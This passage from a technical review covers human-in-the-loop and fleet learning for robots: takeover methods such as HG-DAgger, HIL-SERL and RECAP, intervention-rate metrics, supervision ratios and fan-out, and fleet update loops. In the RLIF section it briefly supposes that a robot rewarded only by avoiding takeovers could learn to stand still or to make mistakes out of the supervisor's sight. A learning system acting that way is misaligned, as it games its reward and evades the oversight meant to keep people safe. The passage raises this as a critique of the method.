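In Kelly and colleagues' version of DAgger, the policy runs until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then has sole control until they hand it back, and only their actions during these recoveries are added to the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, the policy learned faster and more steadily than with the original DAgger or behavioural cloning, measured by collisions and road departures per metre. The original DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy had more control.

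Safety during training depends on the person, and Kelly and colleagues state that the method is unsuitable where people cannot quickly recognise and react to danger.

### HIL-SERL: corrections inside reinforcement learning

HG-DAgger copies the person, so it also copies their slowness and mistakes. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of takeover but let the robot learn from outcomes. Their system, HIL-SERL, extends the SERL software and works as follows:

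1. A person teleoperates the arm for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trains on them and usually exceeds 95% accuracy. The robot receives a reward only when the classifier detects success.
2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises. The person can take over at any step with a 3D mouse and hand control back.
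4. The robot's own steps go into a second buffer. The person's steps go into both.
5. Training draws half of every batch from each buffer and sends the updated policy back to the arm.

Storing corrections in both buffers gives them extra weight. If the demonstration buffer holds 3,000 steps and the other holds 30,000, training samples each corrective step 11 times as often as one of the robot's own steps.

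The table shows some of the results, each from 100 trials. In these tasks, HG-DAgger had the same number of episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of interventions.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success: HG-DAgger | Success: HIL-SERL | Time per attempt: HG-DAgger | Time per attempt: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
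| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

The paper's summary gives training times of 1 to 2.5 hours, but the timing belt task took six hours. A hundred successes in a row are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

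To test how much the corrections mattered, the team replaced them with 200 demonstrations. Success fell to 48% on the memory card task and to 0% on the dashboard task, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. Corrections therefore seem to matter most where the arm has to keep adjusting during contact. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot failed completely at all three tasks.

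Luo and colleagues also warn against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success, because the software then overestimates future reward and training can become unstable. This probably happens because the robot gets credit for situations from which only the person could finish the task.

### RECAP: corrections for a large model

HIL-SERL trains a small policy from scratch for each task. Physical Intelligence's 2025 vision-language-action model instead trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations before it practises. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, call the training method RECAP. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator may take over during an attempt. A second network then learns to predict how many steps remain until success, as in Ghasemipour and colleagues' method.

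Each step costs 1, and a failed episode ends with a large extra penalty. If $V$ is the predicted value, the advantage of an action compares what happened over the next $N$ steps with what the network expected:

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

If the network predicts 400 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 330, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot progressed faster than expected. If the robot had crushed the corner of a box and the prediction had risen to 450, the advantage would be −100. Software marks each action "positive" if its advantage passes a threshold and "negative" if not. The policy trains on all the data with these marks, but during deployment it is always asked for positive actions, so it can learn from bad attempts without copying them.

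RECAP marks every correction as positive without applying this test. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but add that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality or improve subtle things such as speed. RECAP uses corrections to fix large mistakes and leaves the details to the robot's own practice.

In each of two rounds of cardboard box assembly, the robots made 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with interventions. Boxes per hour fell after the first round, then reached twice the original level after the second. Folding and labelling each had a success rate of about 90%. For T-shirts and shorts, the team used no corrections, and two rounds of 300 attempts raised the number of items folded per hour by 50%. In a stricter test, where the collar had to face upwards, two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections produced a 97% success rate. The tasks differ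 too much for these results to show how much the corrections contributed to the gains in box assembly.

On the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policy once made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. People still had to label attempts, intervene and reset scenes during training.

### Methods from 2026

Methods since RECAP have tried to learn more from each correction or to need fewer corrections. Wang and colleagues argue that imitating corrections uses only part of a robot's experience, because the robot's own attempts also contain successes, failures and partial progress. Their 16 robots learned from both autonomous attempts and occasional interventions, typically with a few hours of practice.

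*Learning from Fleet Experience* uses human corrections only at the start, when the robots train with HG-DAgger. The robots later learn by imitating their own successes, and this training prioritizes moments that resemble those leading up to a failure. Success rates on five tasks reached 93.3–99.2%, with 120 trials per task.

Other methods keep a person involved throughout. According to *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), HAPO uses human interventions to steer vision-language-action models away from unsatisfactory movements. Like HIL-SERL, *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts from 20 demonstrations and corrections with a 3D mouse. It also changes how the robot values actions close to those a person chose.

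### When a backstop is also a teacher

If the kitchen robot is sliding a mug towards the edge of the counter, a supervisor who cares only about the mug takes over immediately, while one who cares about the data may wait, because a recovery that the robot finds by itself is worth recording. The HIL-SERL paper reports that policies improve faster when the person makes specific corrections and otherwise lets the robot explore.

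A supervisor who waits before intervening has less time to react. If a robot arm is moving a mug towards the edge of a surface at 0.25 metres per second, and the supervisor needs a second to notice, decide and grab the controls, the mug travels 25 centimetres before the supervisor takes over. If it starts 30 centimetres from the edge, the supervisor can hesitate for only 0.2 seconds.

Timely takeovers also remove accidents from the data. Suppose the robot reaches across the counter 100 times, and 30 of these reaches would break a glass. A careful supervisor takes over in those 30 cases and in 10 harmless ones, and finishes each of these tasks by hand. All 100 episodes end in success, although the robot alone would have succeeded in 70. The episodes contain no violations, so a safety critic trained on them could learn that the reach is harmless. Nobody could tell from the recordings which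 10 takeovers were unnecessary.

The methods differ in what they keep from the moments around a takeover:

| Method | Robot's steps before the takeover | Person's actions |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Discarded | Copied |
| HIL-SERL | Kept in the robot's buffer | Kept in both buffers, with extra weight |
| RECAP | Optionally kept, marked positive or negative | Kept, always marked positive |
| RLIF | Kept, with the takeover as the reward signal | Kept |

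HG-DAgger teaches a policy to recover from trouble but gives it no examples of what caused the trouble. RECAP keeps the cause in its training data but may understate how serious it was. If the raters count a rescued attempt as a success, the large penalty for failure never applies, and a near-accident that takes five seconds to repair is penalized only for 250 steps, at the robot's 50 steps per second. A glass that the person caught at the last moment then counts as a short delay.

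*RLIF* (2023) uses the person's decision to intervene as the reward signal, so nobody has to define a reward for the task. In a simple version, the robot receives −1 at the step where a person takes over and 0 everywhere else. An action $k$ steps earlier has a return of $-\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the return is about −0.60 ten steps before the takeover and −0.08 fifty steps before. The steps just before the takeover are penalized most, without anyone having to find the mistake. This replaces some of the information about failure that the robot loses when a person stops it in time.

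The penalty also depends on the person's judgement. An unnecessary takeover brings the same penalty as a necessary one, and a dangerous movement that nobody notices brings none. If this penalty were the only reward signal, a robot that stood still would get a perfect score. The robot could also learn to make its mistakes where the supervisor can't see them.

### Late reactions and differing operators

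If a person takes over one second late and the robot moves ten times a second, the simple penalty falls most heavily on the ten steps after the mistake rather than on the mistake itself. *Learning from Fleet Experience* handles a similar delay by leaving out the last third of a second of each failed attempt, because the operator may have recorded the failure late. It then uses up to three seconds of the recording before that point to search for related successes.

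Late takeovers also affect safety thresholds. Kelly and colleagues, like Wendl and colleagues, measure a policy's doubt by how much the outputs of several neural networks differ. Kelly's team records the doubt at each takeover and sets a threshold at the average of the last quarter of these records. The team used the threshold to assess the finished policy and proposed that it could later trigger a switch to a more cautious controller. Because the threshold is an average, perhaps half of the takeovers used to set it happened at a lower level of doubt, and in those cases an automatic switch would have acted later than the person did. If people react late and doubt rises with danger, the threshold will also be too high.

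People also handle the same situation differently from one another. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that even a single expert may act differently when a situation recurs, because people act partly on what they remember. If one operator always steers around a jug on the left and another on the right, a policy that learns the average will steer into the jug.

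Giving the two jobs to different people can reduce the conflict. Kelly and colleagues did this when they trained on a real car. One driver made corrections through a second steering wheel and set of pedals, while a safety driver monitored the car at all times. The obstacles existed only in software, so the teaching driver could wait without risking a collision with them. This arrangement needs two people for one machine, rather than one person for many robots. A cheaper option is to teach with plastic cups at low speed, so that waiting does little harm, and to log protective stops separately from corrections.

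### What a falling intervention rate shows

The HIL-SERL paper defines the intervention rate as the share of time steps in an episode during which a person controls the robot, averaged over the last 20 episodes. The rate fell to 0% during training, while HG-DAgger's did not fall consistently. Because the robot also became more successful and faster, the fall is good evidence that it needed less help with the task, but much weaker evidence about safety.

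The intervention rate measures the share of time a human is in control, not the amount of danger. In a 30-second episode, a three-second takeover gives a rate of 10%, and a 0.3-second takeover gives 1%. If a supervisor learns to make shorter corrections, the rate can fall tenfold while the number of dangerous moments stays the same. Interventions in HIL-SERL became shorter as training went on. A nudge that straightens a plug also counts the same as a takeover that prevents a hand injury, if both last equally long.

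Twenty episodes is a small sample. Even if each episode had a 14% chance of needing help, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no interventions in all 20. Luo and colleagues also tested the policies in narrow conditions, without extensive scene randomisation or unstructured surroundings.

The intervention rate also depends on the supervisor. A bored or trusting person intervenes less, and the log looks the same as if the robot had improved. A second person could detect this by reviewing a random sample of recordings and marking the moments when they would have taken over.

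Some dangers, such as a sudden blow from the arm, are over before anyone can intervene. HIL-SERL describes human corrections as impractical for whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and used none, so the intervention rate for that task would have been zero even if the task had been dangerous.

The number of interventions is a poor measure of how safe a robot would be without a supervisor. Suppose a person catches 90% of dangerous mistakes and intervenes in one episode in 100. Over 10,000 episodes, the person prevents 100 accidents, which implies about 111 dangerous mistakes and 11 accidents. If a developer removes the supervisor because interventions are rare, the same policy will cause about 111 accidents over the next 10,000 episodes, ten times as many.

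Success rates recorded under supervision have the same weakness. HIL-SERL notes that HG-DAgger's true success rate was probably lower than its training curve suggested, because frequent interventions led to successes. It therefore tests final policies separately, without human intervention, as does ReF-HIL. A supervisor can still stand by with an emergency stop during such tests, as long as every stop counts as a failure.

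The main measures in HIL-SERL and RECAP do not include collisions, damaged parts or near misses. A more useful record would give takeovers per hour of operation, the reason for each, and what the person thought was about to happen.

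## How many learning robots one person can supervise

HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL assume that a person watches one robot and can take control of it at any moment, so a fleet that learns this way needs as many people as robots. Developers therefore try to have each person look after several robots. They call the number of robots that one person watches or serves at the same time the supervision ratio. The ratio means little without a description of the work, because a robot that needs a reset can wait and lose only some practice time, while a robot about to tip a kettle over someone needs immediate intervention.

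### Five jobs in one ratio

| Job | When it comes up | What happens if the person is late |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for danger | All the time | An accident |
| Taking over | When a mistake begins | An accident or a failed attempt |
| Resetting the scene | After most episodes | The robot stands idle |
| Labelling the result | After every episode | Training data arrives late |
| Repairing the robot | After a fault | The robot stands idle, often for longer |

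Only the first two jobs prevent accidents as they happen. One person could label recordings from dozens of robots, and stop at any time, without endangering anyone, so a high ratio of robots to people for labelling doesn't show that one person can keep that many robots safe. AutoRT's ratio of one person to three to five mobile robots covered both watching and teleoperating.

Repairs are rare but can occupy a supervisor for many minutes. The 96-robot run in *Learning from Fleet Experience* had 30 faults in 660 robot-hours, or one every 22 hours per robot. A person supervising six such robots would face a fault about every 3.7 hours. Compute and network faults, the most common kind, lasted a median of 15 minutes, during which the other five robots would still need watching.

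### The fan-out formula

Researchers in human-robot interaction call the number of robots that one person can control the fan-out. In 2004, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, estimated it by dividing the time a robot stays usefully active after a command by the time a person spends on it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from a closely related version:

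$$\text{robots per person} = 1 + \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring the robot's performance back up.

In the 96-robot run, a typical cycle took 4.1 minutes, or 246 seconds. Assume that each cycle needs 40 seconds of human work for labelling and resetting. This figure is an assumption for the example, not a measurement from the run. The neglect time is then 206 seconds, and

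$$1 + \frac{206}{40} \approx 6.2$$

so one person could serve about six robots, of which about five would be practising at any moment. The whole fleet completed 24 episodes a minute, which at 40 seconds each would keep 16 people working without a break.

Six robots would also keep one person busy 98% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay below that level, one person could supervise only four robots.

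The formula also assumes that the person responds immediately. Cummings and Mitchell add the time a robot spends waiting:

$$1 + \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{waiting time}}$$

One study measured how long drones wait for human help. Each of its 12 participants supervised four simulated military drones in two 30-minute sessions. When several drones needed help at once, a drone waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue. When the operator was free but failed to notice a problem, the delay averaged 264 seconds. Including these waits cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The study had only three people for each type of software, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

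In the example, the fan-out would fall from six to three if robots queued for 35 seconds per cycle and a problem went unnoticed for 264 seconds once every ten cycles. Distance also reduces the fan-out. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (2022) simulates a farm where a supervisor has to leave the control centre to help weeding robots that have failed. If each reset in the example needed a minute's walk, that alone would reduce the fan-out from six to about three.

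Interaction time grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. The first two steps take longer when there are more robots to check and more situations to remember.

People also don't leave robots alone for as long as they could. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by letting simulated robots run until they got stuck, and the results were much too high. Users redirected robots before the robots reached an obstacle, and gave them only short goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can run alone from the time a person thinks it can. In that study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could manage. Perkins and colleagues expect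 this error to grow as people's estimates move further from what the robots can do. Judging how long a learning robot can safely run alone is harder, because every update can change that time.

Measured fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, depends heavily on the task. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood's users gained little from more than about eight simulated robots. These numbers don't measure how many robots a person can keep from causing harm.

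### Two robots in trouble at once

Averages are a poor guide to safety because emergencies can coincide. If each of eight robots needs urgent help 5% of the time, the total demand is 40% of one person's time, which looks comfortable. But if the robots get into trouble independently, two or more of them need help together 5.7% of the time:

$$1 - 0.95^8 - 8 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^7 \approx 0.057$$

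With eight robots, two or more are in trouble at the same time for about 27 minutes of an eight-hour shift. With three robots, this falls to about three and a half minutes, or 0.7% of the shift. When one of the eight robots is in trouble, there is a 30% chance that at least one other is too. With three robots, the chance is about 10%.

A faulty update to a shared policy affects every robot at once. If it raised the share of time that each robot needs urgent help from 5% to 30%, two or more of the eight robots would need help at the same time 74% of the time. Shared equipment can also cause several robots to fail at once. In the 96-robot run, four robots stopped within two minutes of one another when their host computers ran out of memory. A supervisor who copes easily on most days could therefore be overwhelmed by a bad update, so it makes sense to try each update on a few closely watched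 robots first.

### Robots that ask for help

HG-DAgger leaves it to the person to notice when a robot needs correcting. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have the robot ask instead. It hands control to a person in two situations:

- The scene is unfamiliar, which the software judges by disagreement among neural networks, as HG-DAgger does.
- The scene is familiar, but the robot's estimated chance of completing the task is low, for example because a ring has wedged against the peg it should slide over.

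The supervisor sets a budget for requests, such as 1% of time steps. In that case, the software sets each threshold so that about 1% of the situations the robot has already encountered would exceed it. Control returns to the robot when its proposed movements are close to the person's and its estimated risk has fallen well below the level that triggers a request.

Ten people tested this with three simulated robots that had to thread rings onto pegs. While no robot needed help, they played a memory card game. With HG-DAgger, they had no card game and only watched the robots. The table shows averages over 350 time steps:

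| Method | Who decides when to intervene | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

People whose only job was to watch three robots completed little more than half as many tasks as people who played cards until ThriftyDAgger requested their help. People did worse with SafeDAgger, which requested help at badly chosen moments, than with no requests at all.

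The budget limits how often the robot interrupts people, however dangerous the situation is. With a 1% budget, the two thresholds together flag at most about 2% of familiar situations, even if 5% are dangerous. The risk estimate covers only failure at the task, so it would not flag a robot that is about to thread the ring but knock over a glass. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower budget at night, when fewer operators may be available. That is reasonable for collecting data, but for safety, fewer robots should run at those times.

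### Fleet-DAgger: sharing a few people among many robots

Supervisors of a fleet also need a rule for which robot to help first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives every robot a priority score at each time step and sends free people to the robots with the highest scores. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free. Once a person starts helping a robot, they stay for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching.

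Their best-performing rule puts robots in this order:

1. Robots that have broken a constraint and cannot continue, such as a walking robot that has fallen. A person resets them.
2. Robots whose policy is uncertain, again measured by disagreement among neural networks. A person teleoperates them, and the recordings become training data.
3. Robots that a safety critic rates as likely to break a constraint. A person steers them away before they need a reset.

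At the start of training, the rule leaves stuck robots where they are, because the policy is still so poor that freed robots would soon get stuck again. Teleoperation improves the policy faster than freeing them would.

This order makes sense when getting stuck only wastes time. In a kitchen, it could send the only free person to pick up a fallen plastic cup while another arm was about to knock over a kettle. A safety rule would send people first to robots that might harm someone, and would let them abandon a reset to get there.

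The team judged the rules by return on human effort. With $M$ people and $N$ robots,

$$\text{ROHE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N} \cdot \frac{\sum_{t} R_t}{1 + \sum_{t} H_t}\right]$$

where $R_t$ is the fleet's total reward at step $t$ and $H_t$ is the number of people helping a robot at that step. In the experiments, the reward was 1 for each completed task, and the team counted human time in hundreds of steps. A fleet of 100 robots and 10 people that completes 5,000 tasks with 20,000 steps of help scores about 2.5. If it halves the help and completes only 4,500 tasks, it scores about 4.5. The score would rise just as much if the number of accidents had doubled, so it can't serve as a safety measure. The team did count resets separately.

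In simulation, 100 robots shared 10 supervisors. The new rule's return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the other rules, and it completed more tasks in all three test environments. In the hardest one, where a robot hand turned a cube, it also led to more resets. The team attributes this to robots that could not yet do the task getting more chances to drop the cube.

The supervisors in these simulations were trained programs, not people, and they never got tired. Hoque and colleagues list among their assumptions that a supervisor knows the state of every robot and switches between robots instantly. The human operators in the drone study were limited by incomplete awareness and slow switching. Hoque and colleagues also ran a physical test, in which two people remotely supervised four arms that pushed a cube around a board. The new rule was still better, but only by a small margin.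 One reason may be that people choose among equally good pushes, so a robot can be uncertain about which to copy without needing help.

### Ratios since 2025

Recent projects have mostly raised the ratio by removing jobs from people or, like *HELP*, dividing the jobs among them. They differ so much in what people did that their ratios are not comparable:

| Project | Robots | Human work during learning |
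|---|---|---|
| Ghasemipour and colleagues, 2025 | Several per operator | Watching, and ending some episodes by hand |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, 2026 | Up to 96, with a team of operators | Watching, resetting and labelling |
| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | Restoring the scene about every 12 minutes |
| Yin and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | None for up to eight hours |

If a restoration in Fang and colleagues' run took 40 seconds, then by the formula one person could restore scenes for 18 such robots, but might not be able to watch them all.

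In the 96-robot study, operators also had to correct the robots during the initial HG-DAgger stage, so larger fleets needed more corrections. In that stage, success on two of the five tasks stopped rising as the fleet grew, and on a third it fell. The researchers suggest that operators' limited capacity to monitor and intervene is one possible cause. In the later stage, without operator corrections, success generally kept rising with fleet size.

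Companies count supervisors in yet another way. According to Hoque and colleagues, Amazon, Waymo and Zoox were already using remote staff in 2022 to help robots that were at risk or stuck. A company that counts only these remote staff can report far more robots per person than one that also counts the people who watch, reset and repair the robots.

### When a person can still prevent an accident

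A supervisor can prevent an accident only if it takes longer to unfold than the supervisor takes to notice it and act. Take a person who looks at $n$ robots in turn, for $d$ seconds each, and needs $r$ seconds to react. In the worst case, the danger begins just after they look away, so they are certain to be in time only if it takes longer than

$$(n - 1)\,d + r$$

With two-second looks and a one-second reaction, this is 1 second for one robot, 5 seconds for three, 11 for six and 15 for eight. The table applies it to four events:

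| Event | Time available | Can a person stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| An arm hits a free hand | About 0.004 s until the force peaks | No |
| An arm pushes a mug 30 cm to the edge of a counter at 0.25 m/s | 1.2 s | Only while watching that robot |
| A wheeled robot rolls towards stairs 3 m away at 0.25 m/s | 12 s | Yes, with up to six robots and no other work |
| A motor overheats under a constant load, as in Lupu and colleagues' test | About 30 min | Yes, with many robots and a temperature alarm |

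For the mug, the person supervising six robots would have to be looking at the right one already, or turn to it within 0.2 seconds. That would happen less than one time in five.

These limits are optimistic. If the same person also resets scenes, and each reset takes 40 seconds, the 11 seconds for six robots become 51, and the wheeled robot reaches the stairs long before then. Operators also miss things in front of them. Cummings and Mitchell note that people can lose awareness when they have too much to do, and also when they have too little and become bored or complacent. As robots become more reliable, the supervisor waits longer between problems. The 264-second delays in the drone study came from half-hour sessions, so delays may be longer late in an eight-hour shift.

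Dangers that develop within a few seconds need limits that work without a person, such as speed caps, force stops and workspace bounds. For slower dangers, an alarm can call the supervisor to the right robot if the robot can detect the danger. The robot should also stop in a safe position if nobody answers.

Developers can prevent simultaneous emergencies by pausing every other robot while the supervisor deals with one. A robot that needs help 5% of the time needs one minute of help for every 19 minutes it runs. Eight robots would need 8 minutes of help for every 19 minutes the fleet runs, so the fleet would stand still about 30% of the time, compared with 14% for three robots. Pausing works only where a robot can stop safely, so a robot that pours boiling water or carries people's belongings down a corridor needs a supervisor who watches fewer robots, or only that one.

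## Updating a whole fleet from field experience

In a fleet learning loop, many robots send their experience to a central computer, which updates the policy they share and sends the new version back. One robot's experience with a jammed drawer can then help all the others, but a bad update also reaches all of them. An update in the middle of a shift can also change the robots' behaviour after their supervisor has got used to the mistakes they tend to make.

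### One turn of the loop

AGIBOT and its research partners have described such a loop in detail. *SOP* (2026) sets out the basic design, and Wang and colleagues built their 16-robot project on it. The loop has four steps:

1. Act. Each robot uses the latest policy it has received, and a person can take over if an attempt goes wrong.
2. Upload. The robot's computer saves the whole episode and sends it to the cloud when the episode ends. In an eight-hour run of Wang and colleagues' system, half of the episodes were ready for training within 41 seconds, and 99% within 148 seconds.
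3. Mix and update. The central learner trains the policy on examples from the new episodes and from a fixed store of older data. SOP gives every task equal weight. New data supplies 20% to 80% of a task's examples, and its share grows when the policy's recent errors on it are large. Wang and colleagues take about half from each source.
4. Send. The learner publishes the new policy, and each robot loads it between episodes, so that no attempt mixes two versions. Wang and colleagues publish a version every 50 training steps, and robots typically had it 38 seconds later.

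The old data protects skills that the robots are not currently practising, because a network that trains only on recent episodes tends to lose what it learned earlier. But the mix still favours new data. Wang and colleagues' robots collected about 60 hours of experience, compared with 652.5 hours of old data. If the learner samples evenly within each source, a new hour counted about 110 times as much as an old one when the robots had collected six hours, and about 11 times as much by the end. Anything unusual about the first few hours in the field can therefore strongly affect the policy.

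### Sixteen robots and eight tasks

Wang and colleagues trained one policy for eight tasks. In four of them, the two-armed robots restocked shelves, a freezer and an open cooler, or put misplaced groceries back. In the other four, they brewed tea, made fruit juice, mixed cocktails and packed shoes. These longer tasks took three to five minutes and had five to eight steps each.

The older data included 336.6 hours of demonstrations, 128 hours of successful and failed attempts by earlier policies, and 187.9 hours in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. The last group gave the learner many examples of failure that the robots did not have to discover themselves.

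The only reward is a 1 for ending the task successfully, so a neural network called a critic estimates the return that each movement will lead to. The discount factor is 0.9999 per step, with 30 steps a second, so a certain success four minutes away is still worth about 0.49. The first movements of a long task can therefore receive credit for how it ends.

Mixed data makes these estimates difficult, because the same scene may have led to both successes and failures. Imagine that a robot is holding a teapot, and the data contains ten ways of continuing. The critic rates six of them at 0.1 and four at 0.8. The average is 0.38, which makes the scene look poor even though the data shows how to succeed from it. Wang and colleagues' method learns the whole spread of ratings and uses a high point in it. The critic's training target for a movement is

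$$y = r + \gamma^{H}\,\mathrm{Quant}_{\tau}\big(V(s')\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward during a block of $H = 30$ steps, $s'$ is the scene that follows, $V(s')$ is the spread of ratings there, and $\mathrm{Quant}_{\tau}$ is the value at which a share $\tau$ of the ratings lie at or below it. With $\tau = 0.75$, the teapot scene is worth 0.8. The software lowers $\tau$ when the ratings are widely scattered, which makes the target more cautious.

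A scene where six of ten continuations fail can therefore receive the same value as one where all ten succeed. That makes sense if the policy reliably chooses a good continuation, but otherwise it understates the risk.

The last step shifts the policy towards movements that the critic rates highly, while keeping it close to the policy first trained on demonstrations. Failed episodes lower the critic's ratings of the movements that led to them, so the robots can learn from failures without copying them. Human corrections enter the data as ordinary experience, with the person's movements and the episode's final result. Unlike RECAP, the method does not assume that every correction is good. However, when a person rescues an attempt and it succeeds, the robot's movements before the rescue also get credit.

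The table compares scores after four hours of fleet learning, with the same demonstrations as a starting point:

| Method | Four grocery tasks | Four long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84% | 68% | 76% |
| HG-DAgger | 96% | 73% | 85% |
| RECAP | 95% | 77% | 85% |
| Wang and colleagues, stored data only | 97% | 79% | 88% |
| Wang and colleagues, after fleet learning | 99% | 91% | 95% |

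The 95% average combines two kinds of score. The grocery tasks count only complete successes. In the long tasks, evaluators gave each step 1 point, or half a point for a minor imperfection or a single retry. A robot that earned a half point on one of six steps in every episode would score 92%, so a 91% score does not mean 91% of attempts were faultless. Wang and colleagues state that their method does not explicitly model safety during execution, although the tasks included cutting fruit and pouring hot water.

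### Up to 96 robots and a search through past successes

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, by researchers at AGIBOT, Tsinghua University and Infinigence AI, trained a separate policy for each of five tasks. Demonstrations alone gave an average success rate of 36.3%, and human corrections through HG-DAgger raised it to 81.0%. After that, the robots learned only from their own movements.

After each failure, the software compares camera images and joint positions from just before the failure with stored successes from the whole fleet. It finds the ten closest matches, allowing for differences in pace, and adds a second of recording before and after each one. When one robot failed to insert the second flower into a vase, for example, the software found recordings of robots that had inserted it.

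Training then uses these stretches more often. Each short stretch of a successful recording has a priority $w$, which changes after every search:

$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.88\,w_{\text{old}} + \text{overlap}$$

The overlap is 1 if the search returned the whole stretch and 0 if it returned none of it. A new recording starts at 0.5. After one search, its priority is 1.44 if it matched and 0.44 if it did not, so training picks a matching stretch about three times as often as one that did not match. The policy never copies the failed movements.

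The team tested each policy on two robots of the same model that had contributed no training data. The last two columns show the results of this second stage for the smallest and largest fleets:

| Task | Starting policy | Smallest fleet | Largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16 robots) |
| Folding clothes | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 98.3% (16 robots) |
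| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 97.5% (16 robots) |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Packaging a phone | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 98.3% (96 robots) |

With the largest fleets, the average rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. Six people teleoperating the robots through the same tasks averaged 80.7%. For phone packaging, two failures in 120 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6% at 95% confidence.

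The test rules also counted some side effects as failures. A robot failed the flower task if it knocked over the vase or moved it more than 2 centimetres, and it failed the stool task if it poked the table. The rules did not cover every kind of damage, but they were stricter than a check of the final scene.

With 16 robots, phone packaging succeeded 86.7% of the time with the search and 64.2% without it. The version without the search did worse than the starting policy, so imitating a fleet's successes does not by itself guarantee improvement.

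### When more learning made the policy worse

In all five tasks, the smallest fleet ended with a lower success rate than it started with. The falls in phone charging and phone packaging are too large to be chance, but the other three could be. In phone packaging, the policy reached only 70.8% with eight robots and passed its starting success rate with 16. The researchers suggest that a small fleet may not collect a wide enough variety of successes to match its failures. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

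Learning from human corrections could fail even more severely. When a single robot supplied the data, the success rate fell from 63.3% to 1.7% for stool assembly and from 15.8% to 0.8% for phone charging. The researchers suspect that the policy adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. They found the drop by testing on other robots, and a developer who tested only the robot that supplied the data might have missed it.

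Larger fleets fixed this, but the benefit of corrections then levelled off. Phone charging reached 59.2% with 4 robots and stayed there with 8. Phone packaging rose only from 65.0% with 8 robots to 67.5% with 16. Stool assembly stayed at 80.0% with 4 and 8 robots and fell to 63.3% with 16.

### Faults and staff in the 96-robot run

The phone packaging run with 96 robots lasted from 10:37 to 18:30 and produced 9,834 episodes. All the robots stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch. The run's 30 faults, in about 660 robot-hours, affected 22 robots:

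- 19 began with computers or the network.
- Nine were hardware faults in the chassis, joints, battery or sensors. They affected only six robots, so some robots failed repeatedly. Half lasted eight minutes or less, but the longest took 72 minutes.
- Two happened because a robot was not ready, for example because it had no power.

A hardware fault occurred about once every 73 robot-hours of operation. The fleet lost 8.3 robot-hours to the 30 faults, or 1.3% of the total. The loss was small because the system restarts each failed robot separately. The team estimates that stopping the whole fleet for five minutes after every fault would have cut the number of episodes by 14%.

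If a robot's control program crashes while the cloud is computing its next movement, the reply may arrive after the program has restarted and someone has reset the scene. The robot could then make a movement meant for the earlier scene. To prevent this, the system labels each request with an ID for the program run that sent it, and the new run discards replies to requests from the earlier one.

The 1.3% measures lost time, not safety. The log covers events that interrupted data collection, so a robot that cracked a phone screen and kept working would not add to the figure. The published results include no count of collisions, broken objects or near misses.

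The paper does not give the number of operators who labelled episodes, reset scenes and monitored safety, so readers cannot calculate the supervision ratio from it. Outside the lunch break, an average of 65 of the 96 robots were moving at a time, and many of the rest were probably waiting for a reset.

### How an update can cause harm

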